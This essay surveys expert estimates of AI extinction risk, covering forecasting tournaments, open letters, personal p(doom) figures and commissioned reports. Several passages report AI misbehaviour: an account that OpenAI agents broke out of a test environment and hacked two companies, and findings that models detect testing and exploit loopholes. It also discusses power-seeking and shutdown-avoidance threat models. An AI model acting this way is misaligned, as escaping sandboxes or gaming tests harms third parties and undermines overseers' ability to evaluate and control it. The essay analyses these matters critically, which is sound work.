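The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), counted an event as catastrophic only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. According to Saeri and colleagues, estimates of the chance of an AI disaster on this scale by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in FRI's studies. The highest estimate from their own panel is about 60 times the top of that range, but the panel's death threshold was 800 times lower, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

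The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says both groups have "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The experts know more about the subject, while the superforecasters have shown that they can predict events, though none of their successful predictions concerned existential catastrophe.

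*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament with 169 participants, roughly half of them experts and half superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others specialized in fields such as climate change and nuclear weapons.

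Unlike the MIT panellists, FRI's participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast more accurately. This gave them a reason to take opposing arguments seriously and to share what they knew. But nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the prize. For such questions, the organisers asked participants to predict the other participants' answers. This encourages people to understand the opposing view, but someone can predict a group's opinion perfectly without knowing whether the group is right.

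According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, as defined in the tournament, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

These results can be quoted selectively. Saeri and colleagues write that "forecasters" in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that is the AI experts' figure alone. The participants with the best forecasting records put it at 0.38%, and someone who wanted to play down the danger could just as easily quote only that figure.

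According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that months of discussion would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and produce estimates that both groups could accept. The groups didn't reach such estimates for most of the risks, including AI.

The failure has at least two explanations. Each group may have weighed the other's arguments carefully and found them weak, or each may have listened mainly to people it already trusted and treated the other's strength, whether technical knowledge or a forecasting record, as irrelevant to the question. A Delphi study that reported only a final average could hide this disagreement. If FRI had combined everyone's answers into one figure, it would have fallen between 0.38% and 3%, and might have matched the views of very few participants.

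The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has since found that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated progress on several tests of AI ability.

### What the two sides disagreed about

FRI wanted to know why extensive discussion had done little to change people's views. In April and May 2023 it organised an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. It published the results in March 2024, and the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), appeared in the journal Risk Analysis.

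The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants from opposite ends of the debate. The "concerned" group, all of them experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "sceptical" group, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap of almost 20 percentage points shows how far apart informed people can be but doesn't measure how divided experts and forecasters are in general.

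The participants spent many hours reading material and discussing it with the other side. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's mind. To be useful, a crux has to resolve soon, so they concentrated on events that could happen by 2030. One of the strongest cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

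For example, a concerned participant might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of such a finding by 2030 at 25%. She might say she would raise her estimate of the risk to 26% if the finding occurred and lower it to 18% if it didn't. These estimates are consistent because their weighted average is her present estimate (0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 18 = 20). Her opinion doesn't depend much on this crux, since even if 2030 arrived without the finding, she would put the risk at 18%, still far above any sceptic's estimate.

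The real cruxes were similarly weak. FRI calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, or 5% of the gap. Neither group moved much towards the other during the discussions.

The groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a broader set of harms. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore thought that advanced AI could be harmful, but they expected the most dangerous developments to take much longer and people to have time to respond.

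FRI traced the disagreement mainly to these long-term expectations and to more general views about how the world works. The sceptics thought that humans were so numerous and adaptable that predicting their extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence. The concerned participants thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless somebody could show that it was safe. People who start from such different assumptions can each see the same evidence as supporting their own view.

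The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that disagreement about AI risk is not caused by a lack of information or unfamiliarity with opposing arguments, because so much exposure to both would then have changed more minds. The study supports this for its own participants, who already had considerable knowledge and firm opinions. It is weaker evidence about researchers who hardly know the arguments, like many of those in Severin Field's much shorter experiment.

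The collaboration also suggests a limit to what better Delphi studies could achieve. More rounds can correct misunderstandings, and longer comments can bring out arguments that some panellists had missed. But if panellists still disagree about which side has to prove its case, they will probably repeat that disagreement in another round.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and plans to continue it for three years. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. LEAP's main innovation is that it surveys the same panel repeatedly. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so a change in its results can mean either that researchers changed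 their minds or that different researchers replied.

The panel's experts come from a wider range of fields than AI Impacts' respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on the second survey, covers 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Results attributed to this panel's "AI experts" therefore mostly reflect the opinions of people who do not build AI. The same survey was also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

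Most of LEAP's questions are about developments that researchers will be able to check. The second survey covered science and medicine, and asked whether AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The fourth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI's contribution to its own development, technology companies' value and hiring, and the construction of large data centres. The fifth asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on a forecasting test that FRI runs. Good Judgment, a company with an obvious interest in the answer, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that FRI's blog summary had lost the nuance of the full report.

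The most recent results come from the eighth survey, which the panel answered in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers AI's overall impact on society, progress on a test of how long a task AI can complete, and the arrival of AGI. In this survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

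The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit this assumption. Someone who held the median views would give AGI only about a 40% chance of existing by 2050 (80% × 50%).

The two groups' dates are surprisingly close, given how far apart AI experts and superforecasters were on extinction in 2022. The comparison is loose because the people and the questions differ, but it fits FRI's finding in the adversarial collaboration that people who expect very capable AI at about the same time can still disagree sharply about what will happen next.

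LEAP has not updated the tournament's forecasts of extinction. FRI does not list extinction or permanent disempowerment as topics in its introductions to the second, fourth, fifth and eighth surveys. The closest topic it lists is AI's overall impact on society, but a forecast that AI will change the world as much as electricity did, for example, leaves open whether the change will be harmful, let alone fatal. Anyone who cites LEAP for a probability of extinction should identify the exact question, and a forecast that AGI will arrive early is not a substitute.

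## Open letters, personal estimates and commissioned reports

Surveys and Delphi panels put questions to a known number of people, but the signatories of an open letter select themselves, and nobody counts those who declined to sign or never saw it. The estimates that well-known researchers give in interviews have the same limitation. A commissioned report may draw on the views of many specialists, but the judgement is its writers' own. Journalists attribute claims from all these sources to "experts".

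### What a signature shows

An open letter records only who signed it, whereas a survey can record whether a respondent puts a risk at 3% or at 30%. The list of signatures also doesn't show how many people saw the letter and didn't sign. A letter with 350 signatures might have been signed by almost nine in ten of the 400 people approached, or by 3.5% of the 10,000 who saw it. Even a complete count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because people may refuse to sign a text they agree with if they distrust its organisers or fear their employer's reaction.

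In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That spring two MIT students asked people why they had signed it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a pause. Some wanted to attract regulators' attention, and others hoped to give companies an excuse to be more careful. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

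Most of the contributors also did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. The paper was written for a university course and was not peer reviewed. Signatories with reservations may also have been especially keen to explain themselves, so the paper can't show how many of the letter's 50,000 signatories had doubts. But the institute had personally approached hundreds of the early signatories, and even some of them disagreed with much of what they signed.

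### The 2023 statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. According to the sentence, reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", together with other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

According to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The text then reached several leading companies, where some employees signed. By the day of publication it had more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the centre checked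 signatures by e-mail or personal contact, so readers can be fairly sure they are genuine. But a list that spreads this way depends on who knows whom, and this one started with people the organisers expected to be sympathetic.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the text was short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could all sign it. He thought that a list of 30 possible measures would dilute the message. The contrast with the pause letter suggests that he was right. Few people at the leading AI companies signed that letter, which called for a six-month stop to some of the companies' work. Two months later, the chief executives of three of those companies signed the centre's one-sentence statement, which did not require them to do anything specific.

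The sentence gives no probability, deadline, mechanism or policy, which also limits what a signature reveals about the signer's views. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, said the sentence sounds true both to people like him and to people who think the problem is more or less under control. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could also sign in good conscience, since that would still mean eight million expected deaths.

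Two days after publication, one signatory, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered fair, and should have focused on the word "extinction". He may be a rare exception, but nobody asked the other signatories how they had read the sentence, so the list is not even a reliable count of people who think extinction is possible.

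The centre's own press release is headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline turns a claim about priorities into one about the size of a risk. Two problems can deserve equal priority even if one is much more likely, for example because the other is cheaper to prevent or has had less attention.

"AI scientists" is also too narrow a description of the signatories. The centre labels each one as either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". Dario Amodei of Anthropic is an "AI Scientist", while the "Other Notable Figures" include Sam Altman of OpenAI, a US congressman, a professor of climate science and Bill Gates. A newspaper that wrote "350 AI experts" would count people whom the organisers did not describe that way.

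The statement was meant, according to its preamble, to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take AI's most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Hendrycks said that many people in the field expressed their concerns only in private, and that even colleagues believed there were just a handful of "doomers". An anonymous survey might have corrected the number, but it could not have shown a worried researcher, as the statement did, that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, agreed with her.

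Yann LeCun did not sign, and neither did the leaders of Meta, where he then worked. LeCun's other public remarks make his reasons clear. Readers cannot infer the views of most of the thousands of other AI researchers who did not sign, because they may never have received the text.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

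The first signatories were a very mixed group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The total is evidence of public support but weak evidence of expert opinion, since most of the signatories are presumably not AI researchers. A survey of 2,000 researchers is much better evidence of what researchers think.

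People worried about jobs or national security can support the prohibition without worrying about extinction. The institute's introduction to the statement lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and threats to national security before it mentions "even potential human extinction".

Prominent supporters described the demand differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which reproduces the press release on the institute's website, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "experts want to ban it". It also quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Either description can fit the statement, depending on how hard one thinks it would be to reach a scientific consensus on safety. The statement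 doesn't define such a consensus, and a signatory who thinks it impossible is in effect supporting a permanent ban.

Tegmark also said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll published with the statement, 5% supported the current unregulated development, and his figure appears to count everyone else, which would include anyone who had no opinion. In a more direct result from the same poll, 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

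### A letter from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is a letter by people who work at the companies that build the most advanced AI. One copy of the website lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

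The AI workers who signed the letter want tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put it. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, so someone who wants development to continue at full speed in 2026 could sign the letter. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) was less exact. Its headline describes a different request, and the story begins with staff urging the government "to slow the pace" of AI development before it quotes the actual one.

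The signatories' comments show a range of views, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Shengjia Zhao believes AI is very close to exceeding the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger writes that society should be deliberate about AI "if it's true" that the technology will bring as much change as electricity did.

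The letter is mainly useful as evidence of what insiders think. They can see unreleased systems, so their concern about losing control is harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology. Many would also lose money if their companies slowed down. However, the letter doesn't mention extinction, so it doesn't show that 1,171 employees fear it.

Signing also took less courage because Amodei signed and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly welcomed the idea. The timing helped too. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, some employees evidently saw a risk in using their names. In a copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signatories, almost a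 quarter, are anonymous.

Unlike "AI experts", the employees of a few companies can be counted. If 5,000 of them do relevant work, 1,171 signatures would amount to 23% of that group, and if 20,000 do, 6%. Some employees who agree with the letter won't have signed it, so neither figure would measure agreement. That would take a confidential survey of employees at the same companies.

### Personal estimates and p(doom) lists

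Readers often see well-known people's estimates in lists. Wikipedia's article on P(doom) and a page kept by the campaign group PauseAI both give a number or range beside each name. The original statements of five people who commonly appear on such lists contain much that this format leaves out.

The philosopher Toby Ord published his estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Joseph Carlsmith, also a philosopher, gave his in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and later raised it. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, set out several figures in an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. Amodei gave his later that year on a podcast, the Logan Bartlett Show. Hinton's best-known figure comes from a BBC radio interview in December 2024.

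| Person | Figure | Outcome | Time limit | What else the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | Allows for the efforts he expects people to make against the risk |
| Carlsmith | 5%, later more than 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power its makers did not intend | 2070 | Includes the chance that nobody builds such AI by then; excludes misuse |
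| Christiano | 46% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future | 10 years after powerful AI | Includes causes other than AI takeover |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None | Includes misuse and conflict between countries |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction, in press accounts | 30 years, in press accounts | Takes other people's opinions into account |

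Hinton stated less of his estimate in his own words than the others did. According to the Guardian, the interviewer asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse, and he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." The newspaper presented this as the chance of extinction within three decades.

Hinton had also said earlier in 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that he personally put the existential threat above 50%. He usually says 10–20% because other people he knows think the risk is lower. This probably explains why *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as about 50% while newspapers report a much lower figure. Averaging the lower figure with his colleagues' estimates would count those colleagues twice, because that figure already takes their views into account.

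Christiano's post shows why the names can't be ranked either. On one day, he gave these probabilities:

- 11% that most humans die because of an AI takeover
- 20% that most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 22% that AI takes over
- 46% that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years

A list that used the first number would put him near Ord, while one that used the last would make him look more than four times as worried. Lists often give him 50%, a figure from a podcast interview in the same month. His place in the ranking can change without any change in his beliefs, because it depends on which figure the compiler chooses.

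Averaging the estimates would also require a common outcome and a common deadline, and nobody can convert the figures without knowing what each person thinks about the missing parts. Turning Amodei's range into a chance of extinction by 2070, for example, would require knowing how much of it he assigns to disasters that people survive, and how much to later years. Some ranges are also very wide. Jan Leike, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, has given a range of 10–90%, and replacing it with the midpoint of 50% would make an uncertain estimate look definite. Christiano warned readers that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new.

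Even if everyone on a list of personal estimates had answered an identically worded question, the list would not represent the field. People appear on it because they are prominent, were asked and were willing to give a number. Researchers who find the question meaningless are mostly absent.

Personal estimates are more useful when their authors show how they reached them. Carlsmith divided his argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold:

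- It becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that plans, has advanced abilities and understands its strategic position (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Building a version that does not seek unintended power is much harder than building one that does but is still attractive to use (40%).
- Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
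- This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%. A reader who agrees with all of them except the third, which she puts at 80%, would get about 10%. She can then see exactly where she and Carlsmith disagree, which the 5% alone would not show her. People may underestimate steps that look unlikely in isolation, or overlook a route to disaster that skips one of them, but the method lets critics examine the reasoning behind the estimate.

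### The International AI Safety Report

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The second full edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, or systems that can do many kinds of tasks, and focuses on risks that arise from their most advanced abilities.

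More than 30 people wrote the report under Bengio's leadership. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior scientific advisers, to companies and civil-society groups, and to an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of countries includes China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it. By contrast, government delegates approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Without that step, the report is quicker to produce and harder for governments to weaken, but a government's presence on the advisory panel doesn't show that it agrees with the text.

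The writers had "full discretion" over the content, although Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, provided part of the secretariat. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the draft but had no veto.

The report's contributors hold very different opinions about extinction. Bengio, who chaired it, and Hinton and Russell, who were senior advisers, all signed the 2023 statement. The senior advisers also included Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its focus on existential risk, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote a reply to the 2023 statement, quoted by Schneier, that argued for giving more weight to urgent harms. This makes the report a better guide to the range of informed opinion than any letter. "100 experts warn" is a poor summary of it, because the contributors disagree and the report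 carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or any contributor.

Bengio and colleagues deal with disagreement mainly by describing the possibilities. They write, for example, that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI begins to speed up its own development. Bengio writes in the foreword that this edition also draws on forecasts and scenarios by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

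The report classes loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, and defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also found that models had become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The judgement about existing systems came five months before OpenAI disclosed the break-out by its agents, and the available systems soon changed.

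The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, gives the series' clearest account of how likely experts think loss of control is. It states that some consider it implausible, some expect it to happen, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be so great. It does not combine these views into one number.

It was reasonable to leave out a single figure, because the writers' task was to review existing research and a figure would have required them to decide how much weight each camp deserves. The report is also meant for policymakers, who it says face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A description of what is known and unknown helps with that decision more than an average of incompatible opinions.

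In an assessment report, "some experts think this, others think that" could describe an even split or a dispute between 95% of a field and 5%, so minority views can look stronger or weaker than they are. A survey with known sampling is better for finding out how many people hold each view, though assessment reports explain their reasons better.

### The Gladstone report

In November 2022, the US State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises government on AI, under a $250,000 contract. The report became public in March 2024 as *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*. Its three authors spoke to more than 200 people over more than a year, including government officials, security specialists and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

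The authors chose whom to speak to, so those conversations were not a survey, and the conclusions are the authors' own. They identified two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it, and compared the possible effect on global security with that of the introduction of nuclear weapons. In the worst case, they wrote, advanced AI could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". The phrase describes how bad the worst outcome would be and gives no estimate of how likely it is. An asteroid ten kilometres wide would also be an extinction-level threat, but the chance of one hitting the Earth this century is tiny.

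The report does give some probabilities, but for a different outcome. Staff at leading AI companies privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The authors cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. Unusually for this subject, the deadline has passed, and no such incident is known to have happened. The chance of no incident was 96% by the lowest estimate and 80% by the highest, so the outcome counts only slightly against the higher estimate.

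Unlike Bengio and colleagues, Gladstone made strong policy recommendations, including that Congress make it illegal to train AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. The report's language about extinction introduces a case for particular laws.

The report begins with a disclaimer that its contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Time, which broke the story, attributed the warning in its headline to a "government-commissioned report", and CNN to a "State Dept.-commissioned report". Both descriptions are accurate, and CNN also quoted an official who repeated the disclaimer. But they are accurate only because they include the word "commissioned", which is easy to drop when retelling the story. "A State Department report warns of extinction" would attribute to the US government a conclusion reached by three people at a private company.

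## How much weight expert estimates can bear

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction, but many of the people who have made one have also predicted nearer events, such as how well AI would do on difficult tests. In most of the predictions about AI's abilities that can now be checked, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6%.

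Some forecasts by LEAP, the institute's continuing panel, have also reached their target dates or are close to them. The first four rows of the table show the probability each group gave to what happened, and the other rows show median forecasts.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result | Forecast of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened | Too low |
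| Score on MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened | Too low |
| Score on QuALITY (reading test) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened | Too low |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| Best score on hard coding problems, 2026 | – | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Probably too low |
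| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg | Too high |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Too high |

The forecasters expected far more of hydrogen and carbon capture than those industries delivered, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect a lot from their own field.

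Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly.

The coding result is less precise than it looks. The hard section of the LiveCodeBench Pro test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five to score 33%. Earlier models had solved three between them. Even so, five out of 15 is more than twice the median expert forecast for 2026 and matches the one for 2030.

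The task-length forecast concerns software work, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model had roughly doubled that length and almost reached the level the panel expected for December.

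In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compiled a wider scorecard that includes his own misses in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel forecast lower scores, but AI reached 94% in September. He also notes that the median respondent in the 2024 AI Impacts survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof.

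Scorecards compiled before a deadline are biased towards showing that AI progress beat the forecasts. If a panel predicts a score for the end of 2026, a result that beats the forecast can arrive in May, but nobody can confirm that AI fell short until the year is over. This bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI was more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast.

Some experts predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace they and their co-authors had predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected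 within six months usually took six to 18 months.

It isn't clear which kind of expertise helps most. In the tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes forecasting contests run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters also expected too little progress, but it concludes that AI experts did even worse. Someone could therefore argue for trusting either group more by choosing questions on which it did better.

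### From faster progress to greater danger

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction too. Concluding that they did requires assuming that they gave low estimates of the risk because they expected slow progress.

The superforecasters in the tournament gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Suppose one of them reached that figure by assuming a 50% chance that AI powerful enough to do this would exist, and a 0.76% chance that such AI would do it. If she became certain that such AI would exist well before 2100, her estimate would double to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. To go higher, she would have to think such AI was more likely to cause extinction, and AI systems' scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence about that.

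Faster progress could also raise her second figure, because it leaves less time for safety research and new laws. This is a reasonable argument, and the sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration were counting on people having time to respond, so they should probably raise their estimates. How far depends on how much they think the extra time would have helped, which cannot be inferred from the record of test scores.

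The tournament allows a more direct check, because participants' short-run accuracy can be compared with their estimates of long-term risks. If the more accurate forecasters had also been more worried about extinction, that would be some reason to trust the worried. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations were all close to zero, which supports neither the more worried forecasters nor the less worried ones. The check is weak, though, because the participants differed little in accuracy and most of the resolved questions were not about AI.

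Todd's scorecard also gives a reason not to infer AI's consequences too quickly from its abilities. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do by now, but they correctly expected it to have little effect on economic output and employment. Larger effects may still come later.

Hardly any forecasts of an AI disaster cover a period that has already ended. The informal estimates for 2024 in the Gladstone report are a rare exception, but one year without such a disaster is weak evidence against them.

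### Where expert judgement is reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, and the psychologist Gary Klein for his on the skill of firefighters and other professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's judgement. The situation must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confident experts aren't necessarily accurate, because people can feel sure even when neither condition holds.

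Philip Tetlock, now the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist, tested political experts over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the 284 people he studied did no better on average than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. His later work identified superforecasters, who did predict better than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. This large advantage was measured over months, while a forecast for 2100 looks more than 70 years ahead. The same limit applies to the AI systems that, according to the article, now match superforecasters on short-run questions.

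Extinction meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. It has never happened to humans, so nobody has learned which signs come before it, and no forecaster could get feedback on a correct prediction of it. Nobody has a track record of forecasting when AI will match people either, because that has not happened, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted this study for the research organisation RAND, and people checked it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

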